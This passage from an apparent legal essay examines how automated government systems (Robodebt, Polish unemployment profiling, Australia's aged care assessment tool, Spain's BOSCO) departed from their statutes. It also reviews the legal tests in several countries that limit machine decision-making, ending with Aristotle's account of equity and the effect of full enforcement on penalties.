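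Suppose a student earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, or 13 fortnights, and claims no benefit. For the other 13 fortnights she has no income and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight, so she receives exactly what the law allows. But her income averaged over the whole year is A$600 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by half of A$450, or A$225. Over 13 fortnights, averaging produces a debt of A$2,925 that she does not owe.

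A programmer who checked the arithmetic in this example would find no error, but no provision of the Act allowed the government to establish a debt in this way. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal went forward as one that needed no change in the law. The programmers had built what the policy required, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, placed responsibility mainly on senior officials and ministers.

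The scheme in effect required people to disprove debts that the government had not first established. A defender could call averaging a starting point that people could correct with payslips, but many of the alleged debts were years old, and being unable to find the payslips did not mean that someone owed money.

Many people challenged their debts, and some tribunal members rejected averaging from 2017 onwards. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so an outsider comparing the system with decided cases would have had trouble finding the relevant ones. The government did not appeal these decisions or change the scheme. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case, and later repaid more than A$700 million.

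Averaging would have been just as unlawful if an official had done it with a calculator, but automation made it possible to repeat the mistake for hundreds of thousands of people without obtaining their real earnings from employers. In a passage that the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, the Royal Commission concluded that automation, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the harm.

### A quota in place of individual needs

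Poland's system for profiling the unemployed was based on a statute, but the statute did not contain the system's most important rule. From 2014, employment offices sorted every registered unemployed person into one of three profiles. People in profile I could use job placement and, where justified, some other services. Those in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. Those in profile III had no right to any of the regular programmes, but also no duty to look for work.

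The statute required help appropriate to the person's needs but did not explain how to assess those needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors under two headings, distance from the labour market and readiness to enter or return to it. It gave the factors no weights, so the provision was goal-oriented. In 2016 a Polish court also read the rules as calling for an assessment of each case.

The software replaced that assessment with a score based on 24 questions. It filled in eight answers from existing records, and a caseworker filled in the other 16 during an interview. Each answer or combination of answers earned between 0 and 8 points. The software added up the points under each of the two headings, multiplied the sums by coefficients, compared the result with fixed boundaries and recommended a profile.

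Internal reports show that the labour ministry chose the formula by trying out versions on pilot data until about 60 percent of people fell into profile II and 20 percent into each of the others. It did no statistical analysis of what people needed or how likely they were to find work. In 2015 it changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 percent without consulting parliament or the public.

| Profile | First target, per 1,000 people | Later target, per 1,000 people |
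|---|---|---|
| I | 200 | 150 |
| II | 600 | 700 |
| III | 200 | 150 |

For the shares to change in this way, at least 100 of the 1,000 people must move to another profile, even though nothing in their lives has changed. The ministry itself estimated that the change would affect more than 10 percent of the unemployed, a group of hundreds of thousands of people.

The targets helped the ministry cope with a shortage of money. Before the reform, about 90 percent of unemployed people belonged to groups with priority for help, but in 2011 fewer than 13 percent received any. More funding was hard to obtain, and profiling reduced the number of people who could ask for help. A defender could point out that employment offices had always had to ration places, and that a single formula made them do so more uniformly. But the Polish parliament, which could have voted on a quota, enacted a test of individual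 needs and was never told about the quota that shaped the results.

The questionnaire also departed from the law. The regulation referred to a person's "reasons" for registering, but the software accepted only one main reason. People who registered were legally entitled to free public health insurance, yet giving this as their reason counted as a sign that they were less employable. Another question asked what people would do to improve their chances of finding work. The possible answers included working without a contract, although the Labour Code requires a written one. According to the ministry's handbook, every answer except unwillingness to do anything showed a good attitude.

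### Who wrote the Polish formula

Most of the work on the formula came before there was a law to translate, so these discrepancies may not be the translation errors they appear to be. The ministry began in June 2012 and had a first version, with questions and scores, by 31 January 2013. Parliament did not enact the statute until 14 March 2014, and the minister issued the regulation that May. The ministry had finished the questionnaire in the same month that it published a draft of the regulation. The questionnaire probably shaped the list of legal factors more than the reverse.

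Ministry officials wrote the questions with managers and caseworkers from eight employment offices, and agreed on the initial scores through discussion. A statistician joined later to improve the questionnaire and fit the formula to the chosen shares. The ministry kept the main decisions and used the software to make them less visible, which differs from the pattern that worries critics of system-level bureaucrats.

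Some members of the team saw the formula as a way around laws they considered bad. They particularly disliked the link between registration and health insurance, which the ministry had tried and failed to change. Techniques for faithful coding offer little protection when the people building a system do not want to follow the law.

Caseworkers could reject a recommended profile if they gave a reason, but they changed fewer than 4 percent. The recommendations may have been good, or caseworkers may have lacked the time or confidence to disagree. The figure also understates disagreement, because caseworkers sometimes entered answers that would produce the result they wanted.

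The ministry kept the scoring formula secret, arguing that people who knew it would manipulate their answers. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog organisation, obtained it after an administrative court ruled in 2016 that it was public information. In 2018, in case K 53/16, the Constitutional Tribunal held that the legal basis for profiling was unconstitutional, mainly because the rules on which personal data the offices could process were in the regulation, and the constitution required them to be in a statute. The Tribunal also observed that the questionnaire elaborated on the listed factors and so changed them.

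A new government withdrew profiling in 2019. Parliament could have met the Tribunal's main objection by moving the list of data into the statute, but that would have left the 15-70-15 target in place.

### An assessor who may not disagree

Polish caseworkers could reject the computer's recommendation. Australia removed that power in November 2025, when it introduced the Integrated Assessment Tool as part of its aged care reforms. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, and two algorithms then determine, among other things, how much funding the person receives for care at home and how high they rank in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the method as a rules-based algorithm. Funding has eight levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Placing someone one level too low can cost them between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a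 year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that the legal rules do not let assessors replace the assessment tool's result on eligibility, funding or priority, even if they consider it clinically inappropriate. The tool therefore complies with the rules when its result stands despite an assessor's objection. Any departure from what parliament wanted is a mismatch between those rules and the purpose of the reform, which includes helping older people stay in their own homes. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) argues that the programme is not yet achieving that purpose, and lists flaws in the tool among the causes, along with long waits, higher prices and the structure of co-payments.

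The ban on overrides reasonably aims to give thousands of people consistent results, and Coglianese defends automated disability decisions on the same ground. However, the algorithm can only treat the answers it receives consistently. Two assessors may describe the same woman differently, particularly if one visits her and the other telephones. An official told a Senate committee that about 24 percent of assessments took place by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. An assessor who cannot change the result might also be tempted to adjust the answers, as some Polish caseworkers did, which would make the results less consistent.

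It is less clear who made the choice here than in the other cases. The Hindustan Times article says the government explicitly removed the override against expert advice, and quotes Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, on her "fury" at what the tool had become. At the Senate hearing, an official could not say when the government was first briefed on possibly using an algorithm.

### What the aged care investigation covered

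Hundreds of complaints led the Ombudsman to investigate. His report of 26 October 2026 found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). He said the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created (Orange City Life, *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*). The government had given the impression that it had tested and consulted on the current model, but the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions and earlier legislation (UA.News, *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*). The department had also failed to check that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

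The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically accurate. In April, HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) had reported critics' frustration that the inquiry would examine complaints about the tool rather than the tool itself. The report includes serious individual cases, such as a woman with a progressive neurological illness who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. These cases justify the clinical evaluation the Ombudsman recommended, but they cannot show how often the tool is wrong.

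Other public evidence does not settle this either. The best test would follow a large group of people and check whether those at each funding level received enough care to do well. According to the Hindustan Times article, there is no published evidence that anyone has done this, and experts instead estimated how much support different answers implied. The tool also combines 11 assessment instruments, each with its own error rate. If each gave the right answer 97 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for about 72 percent of people. Many of the errors would be too small to change anyone's funding level, so the remaining 28 percent is not an estimate of how many people receive the wrong amount.

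The Ombudsman made ten recommendations, including a change in the law to let assessors override the algorithm. In a November 2026 interim report with 19 recommendations, a Senate committee called for the same change to be made immediately. Senators argued that the algorithms frequently underestimated people's needs, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, writes that the committee also linked flawed scoring to severe delays in care.

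The government has so far acted more cautiously. Ministers acknowledged that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right" and promised an independent review in the first half of 2027. The government also expects to open a new route in January 2027 for reviewing results in exceptional circumstances. After the Senate report, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, defended the government's spending and blamed unspent money on providers that had been slow to expand.

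The Ombudsman doubted that letting assessors refer mistakes to the department would be enough. A referral takes time, and more than 106,000 people were already waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June. An override at the interview would be faster, but it would also let different assessors reach different results again, so the department would need to record each override and the reason for it. Those records could show where the scoring goes wrong, which the department cannot learn while assessors have no way to disagree.

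### Sorting the causes

The four systems failed for different reasons, and a check that would have exposed one failure could easily have missed another.

| System | Cause | Check that could expose it | Check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Compliance Framework | Law changed, system did not | Compare each amended provision with the program | Test the program against old business rules |
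| Robodebt | No legal basis | Ask which provision authorises the calculation | Verify the arithmetic |
| Polish profiling | Hidden policy choice | Publish the formula and the targets behind it | Confirm that the questionnaire covers all 15 factors |
| Integrated Assessment Tool | Discretion removed by rule | Compare results with clinical judgement and later outcomes | Compare the software with the rules |

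Some cases have more than one cause. Polish profiling also replaced an individual assessment with a nearly automatic score, and the aged care scoring contained policy choices that the public could not see until the department published some of the rules on 6 October 2026.

Vague language explains fewer of these departures than the sceptics' argument might suggest. "Must" and "may" are easy to tell apart, and a fortnight's income is a definite amount. Vagueness mattered most in Poland, where words such as "appropriate" and "needs" allowed the ministry to add a quota. A better method of translating statutes into code would have helped only where someone had a valid law and wanted to follow it. In the Australian unemployment system, it might have helped if it had made officials discuss what "may" required.

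The cases also show that a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in each decision, is not always enough. In the unemployment system, an official considered every excuse and had the legal power to spare the payment, but the process left no point at which to use that power. Polish caseworkers could override their system but seldom did. Aged care assessors sometimes want to disagree with the algorithm but are not allowed to. Letting officials override Robodebt calculations would have protected some people, but the government would still have had no right to raise the other debts. An override is useful only if officials have the legal power to use it, a step in the process where they can do so, enough information, and time to think.

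### How common are such failures?

Four well-documented failures show that automated systems can depart from their statutes in countries with working courts and parliaments, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens. If a government runs 1,000 automated systems, 50 of which are unlawful, and investigators discover one in ten of those, the public learns of five scandals. The public would also learn of five if 500 were unlawful and investigators discovered one in a hundred. A newspaper reader cannot tell these situations apart without knowing how many systems exist and how thoroughly anyone has examined them.

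People often discovered these departures through luck or persistence. Lawyers working on something else brought the error in the unemployment system to light. The Polish formula became public because an organisation went to court for it. Aged care drew attention through complaints, but people rarely complain when they receive too much. A program that overpaid everyone slightly could therefore depart from its statute for years without anyone objecting.

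Three of the four cases are Australian, but this does not show that Australia's systems are worse than others. Australia has had a royal commission, an active ombudsman and Senate committees that question officials in public. A country with no such investigations might have just as many unlawful systems but fewer known cases.

The error rate depends on the group used to calculate it. Because officials never exercised the new discretion, every cancellation under section 42AF(2) in that period was unlawful, an error rate of 100 percent. But the 964 people affected were only about 0.14 percent of the 699,105 people in the employment service in May 2025. The total also depends on the provision examined. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted concerns about cancellations under section 42AM and cited a Guardian article on an analysis that put the number of unlawful cancellations above 300,000, but he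 did not investigate those cancellations.

Audits provide more systematic evidence than scandals, but they cover only the questions someone chose to ask. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the unemployment software against policy and business rules, while a separate legal review examined whether decisions followed the Act. The aged care investigation covered administration and law and left clinical accuracy to others. Auditors also tend to choose systems that already look risky, so serious faults are probably more common among audited systems than among all systems.

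These cases also don't show whether officials working without the software would have followed the law more closely. The Dutch officials who cut girls' grants because the girls could sew made unlawful decisions without a computer, and nobody counted those either. A fair comparison would need a random sample of automated systems and a random sample of decisions from each. Lawyers from outside the agency would have to work out the correct result from the statute, both for those decisions and for decisions that officials made by hand. Random tax audits in the United States, which measure how often taxpayers get the law wrong, show that a government can collect this kind of evidence.

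## When the law allows a machine to decide

A program's decisions could match the statute in every sampled case and still be unlawful, because the law also limits who may decide and by what procedure. Most of these limits are older than computers, and judges have had to work out how they apply to software. Germany and a few other countries have added rules specifically for automation.

### An objective function as an "intelligible principle"

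The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not transfer that power. But Congress may let an agency work out how to implement a law if the statute provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. A Harvard Law Review case note, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), describes this test as "remarkably lax". The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935.

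Coglianese and Lehr think machine learning passes the test easily. Officials must give a learning algorithm an objective function before they can run it, and a goal clear enough to program should satisfy a court. They also consider the stricter rule against giving lawmaking power to private parties, a practice the Supreme Court has called "obnoxious". Private parties may use such power for their own benefit, but an algorithm has no interests of its own.

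The first of these arguments has a gap, because the principle has to come from Congress, but officials or contractors normally write the objective function. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an agency can make up for a statute's lack of an intelligible principle by adopting a limit of its own. An employment agency that must offer training where "most appropriate" could pursue any of several precise goals, and someone at the agency has to choose one. That choice can't make the delegation valid, because validity depends on whether "most appropriate" is itself a sufficient principle.

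The argument is much stronger if the statute itself contains the function, as Cuéllar and Huq propose, because Congress would then have stated its goal more exactly than usual. A coded-rule system raises the issue less often, since a detailed statutory rule leaves only gaps to fill, such as the number of days in a week.

The Supreme Court had a chance to tighten the intelligible principle test in 2025. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 authorises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect contributions from telecommunications companies for a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. A private company helps administer the fund. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, challenged the arrangement. It asked the Court to abandon the test, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation.

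The Court rejected the challenge by six votes to three. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* (2025) quotes its holding that neither Congress nor the FCC had made an "impermissible transfer of authority". The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* calls the majority opinion a "ringing reaffirmation" of the earlier cases, which require a delegation to include instructions that sufficiently constrain the agency.

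The Court also rejected Consumers' Research's argument that a law that raises revenue needs a numerical limit. Congress can therefore keep enacting goals without weights and letting agencies choose the weights. The nondelegation doctrine would probably not have stopped the IRS from targeting either overclaimed credits or total unpaid tax.

The part of the ruling about the private company could matter more for software. The Court found that the FCC kept ultimate authority over its administrator. An agency that buys a system could claim the same authority if it can examine and reject the vendor's choices. That claim is much weaker if the vendor keeps the formula secret, because officials can hardly reject a choice they don't know about.

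### Software that fixes a reading of the statute

Even when Congress has validly delegated a task, the agency's program may misread the statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision that overruled *Chevron*, requires judges to find the best reading of it themselves.

Suppose a federal benefit is for people who "live alone", and a computer program refuses anyone who shares an address with another adult. A woman with a live-in carer sues. Before 2024, the agency could have won by showing that its address test was a reasonable reading of an unclear phrase. Now the judge decides whether she lives alone. If she does, the program has probably wrongly refused every claimant in her position.

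The agency has more discretion if Congress gave it the choice. In *Loper Bright*, the Court accepted that a statute can let an agency define a term, fill in details, or use the flexibility of a word such as "appropriate". Judges then check that the agency stayed within Congress's limits and reasoned properly. If the statute let the Secretary define "living alone", the address test might stand. But the agency would have to show that it had considered the definition, which would be difficult if a programmer had picked the test because the address data was available.

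Judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially if officials reached it carefully and have applied it consistently. A program that has run unchanged for twenty years is consistent, but if nobody recorded why it uses the address test, the judge has no reasoning to assess.

Learned systems have a further problem when a statute guarantees a benefit to everyone who meets its conditions. A court must decide whether the particular claimant meets them, and a model's estimate that she probably does not is at most evidence. An agency that pays whenever the probability of entitlement exceeds one sixth has chosen how to manage its errors rather than interpreted the statute.

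*Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* points out that Justice Elena Kagan also cited *Loper Bright* in the FCC case, while reading the 1996 statute to give the FCC relatively limited powers. The paper comes from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which favours stricter limits on delegation. When a court upholds a broad statute by reading it narrowly, the agency's software has to follow the narrower reading. This protects the legislature's choices better than the nondelegation test does, but only after someone sues.

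### When buying software makes policy

Governments often buy their systems from outside companies. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that an agency can make policy this way without noticing. Someone has to decide what a system optimises, which outcome it predicts, what data it learns from and how staff interact with it. If the agency treats the system as ordinary equipment, the vendor makes these decisions.

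The main example is COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a person is to offend again. Wisconsin judges consulted it in sentencing, but the state does not allow them to use gender as a sentencing factor. When a defendant named Loomis challenged the software, the state explained that COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment but compared each person with a group of their own gender. The case reached the state's supreme court, yet no court established exactly how the software used gender.

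Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. The federal government conceded in 2017 that the use of gender in such assessments raised "a serious constitutional question". But it advised the Court not to take the case, because it was unclear how COMPAS, whose vendor kept its workings secret, accounted for gender. The Court declined to hear the case, which left the legal question unanswered.

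Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin officials ever deliberated about gender. They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail on how it was developed. Most jurisdictions had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve or how to measure success. Some officials may have known more than they disclosed, since most of the courts in the study claimed to be exempt from the requests. But it is harder to explain missing records of a system's purpose that way.

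American procurement law is meant to secure good prices, fair bidding and competition. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge a contract, so the people whose cases the software will decide have no say. Contracting is also largely exempt from the procedures for making policy, such as public comment. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to follow policymaking procedures when a design choice restricts officials' later discretion or favours one value over another. Agencies would consult technical experts, assess the likely effects, involve the public and give reasons. They would also need "contestable" systems, which show officials the value judgments built into them and let people revise those judgments.

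For a coded-rule system, this would mean publishing choices such as which of two conflicting exceptions prevails. For a learned system, the agency would have to publish more, including the target variable and how it weighs wrongful refusals against wrongful payments. The agency might also have to repeat the procedure after retraining the model, because new data can change who gets a benefit even if nobody changes the goal.

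The proposal needs a threshold, because almost every line of code restricts someone's discretion and an agency that consulted the public on every line would never finish. Nav's team had 190 conditions to interpret for a single benefit, many of them probably uncontroversial. An agency could reserve the full procedure for choices that affect many people or large sums. But it would often learn what a choice does only after testing the system, so it would have to consult before signing a contract that makes changes expensive.

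### Discretion as the dividing line

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an agency to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of judgment". Tax and social security have their own procedural codes with separate rules on automation.

A seven-year residence requirement would pass this test if a law authorised the automation. A provision that lets an official decide whether support is "appropriate" would usually fail. Section 35a concerns the type of power the legislature gave, so the technology makes no difference. A learned system could in principle check the residence requirement, but an agency would struggle to justify using one to estimate a result it could calculate.

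The line does not exclude every vague phrase. In German law, an agency has a margin of judgment only where courts accept that it has the last word on how a term applies. For most vague terms, courts fully review the agency's decision. An agency could therefore argue that whether two people "treat each other as spouses" is a legal question with one right answer. On that view, the agency has no margin of judgment and may automate the answer with a two-year address rule. A court could still reject that rule as a bad reading of the phrase.

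Section 35a also doesn't cover software that only recommends a decision. If an official issues the decision after looking at a computer's score, it is not fully automated, even if the official hardly ever disagrees with the score. The Polish profiling system could have counted as not fully automated, since caseworkers approved the profiles, though they seldom changed one.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, took a different approach in April 2019, when it ruled on software that had assigned teachers to schools, sometimes far from home, without an explanation they could follow. The court welcomed automation in such large, standardised procedures but treated the algorithm as a legal rule in mathematical form. It held that the public must be able to learn how the rule works in terms they can understand, and that judges must be able to review it completely. The software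 may not exercise discretion while it runs, so the agency has to weigh the competing interests when it sets the rule.

Schartum's description of programming as hidden quasi-legislation fits this view well. The Italian court accepted that programmers and officials make rules, and concluded that they therefore have the ordinary duties of rule-makers.

In a second ruling that December, the court saw no reason to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion. It required that people can find out about the algorithm and understand its logic, that a human can check and overturn the result, and that the algorithm does not discriminate. In Italy, an agency could therefore use software to allocate training places even where section 35a would reserve the decision for an official. A coded-rule system can meet the Italian conditions if the agency publishes its rules in plain language. With a learned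 system, the agency may be able to explain the goal and the data but not why one teacher got a post near home and another did not.

### Whether a decision needs a mind

In Australia's Pintarich case, the majority of the Federal Court held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The tax office's letter about a debt was an outward act, but it did not express a conclusion that anyone had reached. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision has to change as agencies change how they make decisions.

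Under the majority's test, a fully automated system, coded or learned, might issue thousands of letters that look like decisions but have no legal effect. Australian legislatures often avoid this by enacting that a computer's output counts as the decision of a named official, as the social security legislation does. Such a provision gives the output legal force, but it does not show that anyone considered what the statute required the official to consider.

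The New South Wales Ombudsman applied similar reasoning to garnishee orders, which require a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account. The state's revenue agency used software to issue these orders for unpaid fines, emptying some people's accounts. Under the Fines Act, the commissioner "may" make an order, so someone had to decide whether to make one. In 2021 the Ombudsman, relying on a barrister's opinion, reported that the original system had been unlawful because the software issued orders without any official making that decision.

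The mental-process test hurt the citizen in Pintarich's case but would have helped the debtors in New South Wales. It protects the legislature's choice to give discretion to an official, as long as courts look at what the official did. A person who approves 500 orders with one click has acted, but it is hard to believe that they thought about each of the 500 debtors.

### The chance to object first

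English law produced a test that does not depend on computers. Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can include money for rent. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can pay this money directly to a landlord and deduct more from the benefit to pay off rent arrears. The Intermediary's *Automatic rent deductions from benefits under review after legal challenge* reports that the DWP's system automatically approved landlords' requests to deduct up to 20 percent of a tenant's monthly benefit, without consulting the tenant.

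Nathan Roberts, who was in dispute with his landlord over repairs, challenged the arrangements, and the High Court ruled in his favour in January 2025. According to a passage quoted in *Universal Credit diversionary/recoupment payments to landlords* (Housing law and policy in Wales, 2025), the minister could not lawfully tell decision-makers that they did not need to let claimants respond before the payments started.

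The court's reasoning mainly concerned the tenant's missing chance to respond, although press reports concentrated on the computer program. A later High Court judgment in another tenant's case, *Shakoor v The Secretary of State for Work & Pensions* (2026), explains what had gone wrong with the direct payments. Internal guidance described social landlords as "trusted partners" whose requests staff could grant "without further investigation". DWP's decision-maker was a person who clicked options on a screen, and following the same guidance on paper would have been just as unlawful.

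Asking the tenant also served the law's purpose. Under the regulation on direct payments, the minister may pay someone other than the claimant only if this appears necessary to protect the interests of the claimant or certain family members. The judge in Roberts's case stressed that the power was not "a handy rent-collection mechanism" for landlords. A landlord knows how much rent is owed, but may not know, or may not mention, that the tenant is withholding it because the roof leaks.

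DWP accepted in Shakoor's case that its original decision, in May 2024, had been unlawful. The department had neither asked for her views nor given proper reasons. A member of staff who could find no record of arrears had suggested on the phone that the council might want to "cut out the middleman". DWP invited her to send evidence and decided again in August, with the same result. A right to respond therefore does not guarantee a different decision, though Shakoor argued that the second review was also inadequate.

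DWP has since changed its guidance so that, from December 2025, tenants have 14 days to object and provide evidence, and a DWP agent decides whether to pay the landlord directly. A coded-rule system can easily include such a pause. The pause is less likely to help when the system is learned, because a tenant who could answer a claim that she owes two months' rent can't do much with a notice that a model has put her in a high-risk group.

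American courts would weigh the cost of a hearing under *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Coglianese and Lehr expect algorithms to do well under that test, because the person's interest is the same whoever decides and machine learning can reduce both errors and expense. But an average error rate doesn't show who bears the errors. If officials wrongly refuse 8 claimants in 100 and a system wrongly refuses 5, the system looks better, yet all five may be people with unusual households whom an official would have understood after a short conversation. Those claimants would benefit most from a hearing.

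### Access to the code

People can respond to a system's reasons only if they can find them out. Spain's BOSCO program decides who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable consumers. The electricity company enters the applicant's details, and the program returns a green or red flag, which the company has to follow. The program usually gives no reasons for a refusal.

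Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, believed that BOSCO was wrongly rejecting some widows and demanding from large families a form of consent that the rules did not require, so it asked for the source code. In 2019 Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results but not to the code. Two courts upheld the refusal, citing intellectual property and the danger that attackers would exploit weaknesses in the program. The second court added that people could still challenge BOSCO's decisions.

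The Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) disagreed in the latest ruling in the case, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, issued on 11 September 2025. Unlike the Italian court, it accepted that BOSCO is a computer program, protected by copyright, and not an administrative act or a regulation. But it held that a description of how the program works was not enough, because without the code nobody could check exactly whether the program's instructions followed the legal conditions for the discount.

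The court gave little weight to the state's copyright, because the government had written the program to perform a public duty rather than to sell it. It took the security risk more seriously but pointed out that disclosing any program carries some risk. If that were enough for a refusal, no government program would be open to inspection. Outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses early, and an agency can impose conditions such as confidentiality. The judges also noted that Spain had no independent authority checking such programs, and that one mistake in an automated system is repeated across many cases.

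The ruling gives Civio a right to see the code but does not decide whether BOSCO applies the law correctly. Someone still has to compare the code with the law to find that out. The court also weighed the facts of this case, including Civio's role as a public watchdog and the importance of the discount to poor households, so other applicants may not get the same result.

Access to source code suits a coded-rule system, because the code contains the conditions the system applies. A learned system's code mostly describes how to train and run a model, so a reviewer would also need the fitted parameters, the objective function and probably the training data. The Tribunal Supremo emphasised that BOSCO's code contained no personal data. Training data often does, and a court might weigh privacy more heavily if asked to disclose it.

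### Which test would have caught the change to "may"?

The Australian unemployment system is a useful test case because it definitely departed from the law, and nobody intended it to. Parliament changed "must" to "may" in 2022, but the computer went on cancelling payments for more than two years. The table applies each test to that error as if the test had been part of Australian law.

| Test | Mainly protects | Would it have caught the error? |
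|---|---|---|
| Nondelegation | Congress's role as lawmaker | No, because the statute was valid |
| Independent reading by judges | What the legislature enacted | Yes, once someone sued |
| Policymaking procedure for purchases | The public's say in design | Only if the agency repeated it after the amendment |
| German limit on full automation | Discretion the legislature gave to officials | Yes, if someone rechecked the system against the new wording |
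| Italian duty to disclose the rule | People affected, and courts that review the rule | Yes, if someone compared the rule with the new wording |
| Mental process | Discretion the legislature gave to officials | Possibly, because nobody had decided to cancel |
| Right to respond first | People affected | Unlikely, because staff had no step for using the discretion |
| Access to code | Courts, watchdogs and people affected | Yes, if a reader knew of the amendment |

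The right to respond is more useful in other cases. If Robodebt had required officials to prove each debt and to hear from people before raising it, many of the people affected would have owed nothing. In the unemployment system, people could explain themselves, but staff could act on an explanation only if it counted as a reasonable excuse.

The tests also differ in which hidden choices they can reveal. Access to the code could have revealed the scoring formula in Poland, but not necessarily the quota that the ministry had used to tune it. Requiring the ministry to publish its reasons for the formula would have been more likely to reveal the quota, as long as the ministry gave its true reasons.

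Most of these protections depend on someone going to court or asking for documents. A jobseeker whose payment stopped in 2023 had little reason to suspect that one word in section 42AF(2) had changed, and would have found it hard to research the law during four weeks without income. The German limit could work even if no claimant acts, because an agency would have to confirm that a decision involves no discretion before automating it and ought to check again when the law changes. But the Australian department that drafted the amendment believed it changed nothing in practice, so it might have certified the system as lawful in good faith unless a lawyer outside the policy team had to agree.

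## Whether exact execution of a statute is desirable

Suppose an agency passes every test that courts and legislatures have devised. Parliament authorised the automation, outside lawyers compared the program with the Act, and every decision follows the Act's wording. A claimant who loses her benefit might still think the result is wrong, and the legislators might agree with her.

### Aristotle's case for equity

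Aristotle explained in the fourth century BC how a correct application of a good law can go wrong. He reasons in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that all law is general, but that on some matters nobody can make a general statement that is always correct. Lawmakers therefore write rules that hold in most cases, knowing that the rules will sometimes give the wrong result. Aristotle blames this on the irregularity of human affairs, not on the law or the lawmaker. When the general words do not fit a case, he thinks it right to supply "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present".

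He called this correction equity, and compared it to the lead rule that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone. On this account, equity serves the lawmaker's purpose. A program that refuses the housing supplement to a disabled tenant because her carer sleeps in the spare room follows the words "lives alone". But if someone had mentioned carers during the debate, members might well have added an exception for them, as they did for children. People who think correct interpretation includes such corrections would say the program applies the statute literally but not faithfully.

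The argument works only if an official can tell an oversight from a choice. An applicant for Norwegian citizenship might have spent 65 days abroad in one year, over the two-month limit, because her father was dying. The legislators may have overlooked such cases, or they may have thought of them and decided that a limit anyone can check was worth some harsh results. If they did decide that, an official who makes an exception is overruling the legislature while claiming to help it.

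Aristotle adds that an equitable person tends to take less than his share even when the law is on his side. An agency can do this by forgiving a debt it is owed. This is harder when the budget is fixed, because generosity to one claimant may use money that another needs.

A programmer could add an exception for live-in carers, which would help the next tenant in the same position. But the exception is also a general rule. It would cover a carer who is the tenant's well-paid sister and shares the rent, so someone would have to correct it too.

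### Penalties set for partial enforcement

Legislators usually know that the police will not catch everyone. The premises of the argument from expected leniency are that legislators choose a penalty with a certain rate of enforcement in mind, and that a machine can detect far more offences than they expected. If both are true, a machine that applies the same penalty every time will punish people more than the legislature intended.

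For example, suppose the fine for speeding is $200. A driver briefly exceeds the limit 100 times a year, and the police catch her twice. Then the state requires a sensor in every car.

| Enforcement | Offences | Fines | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police patrols, $200 fine | 100 | 2 | $400 |
| Sensor, $200 fine, same driving | 100 | 100 | $20,000 |
| Sensor, $200 fine, driver slows down | 10 | 10 | $2,000 |
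| Sensor, $4 fine, same driving | 100 | 100 | $400 |

Even after she cuts her offences by 90 percent, she pays five times as much as before. If legislators wanted her driving to cost her about $400 a year, they would have to reduce the fine to $4.

The technology for executing a statute exactly is familiar. In *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, Blass discusses a proposal for phones that warn speeding drivers and points out that the same phones could write tickets.

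The first premise is the weaker one. Legislators may have chosen $200 because they thought a speeding driver deserved it, and the police may catch few drivers only because there are few police. In that case, complete enforcement gives the legislators what they wanted. A textualist would add that the fine is $200 per offence regardless of what anyone expected. The argument is more convincing if there is evidence that legislators expected incomplete enforcement, such as a debate in which members raised the fine while relying on the police to ignore drivers who were slightly over the limit.

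The argument also does not show that patrols are better than sensors. When the police stop 2 percent of speeding drivers, who pays can depend on luck or an officer's prejudice. A $4 fine for every speeding driver may be fairer than a $200 fine for the few who are stopped. Legislators who introduce sensors should therefore reconsider the penalty at the same time.

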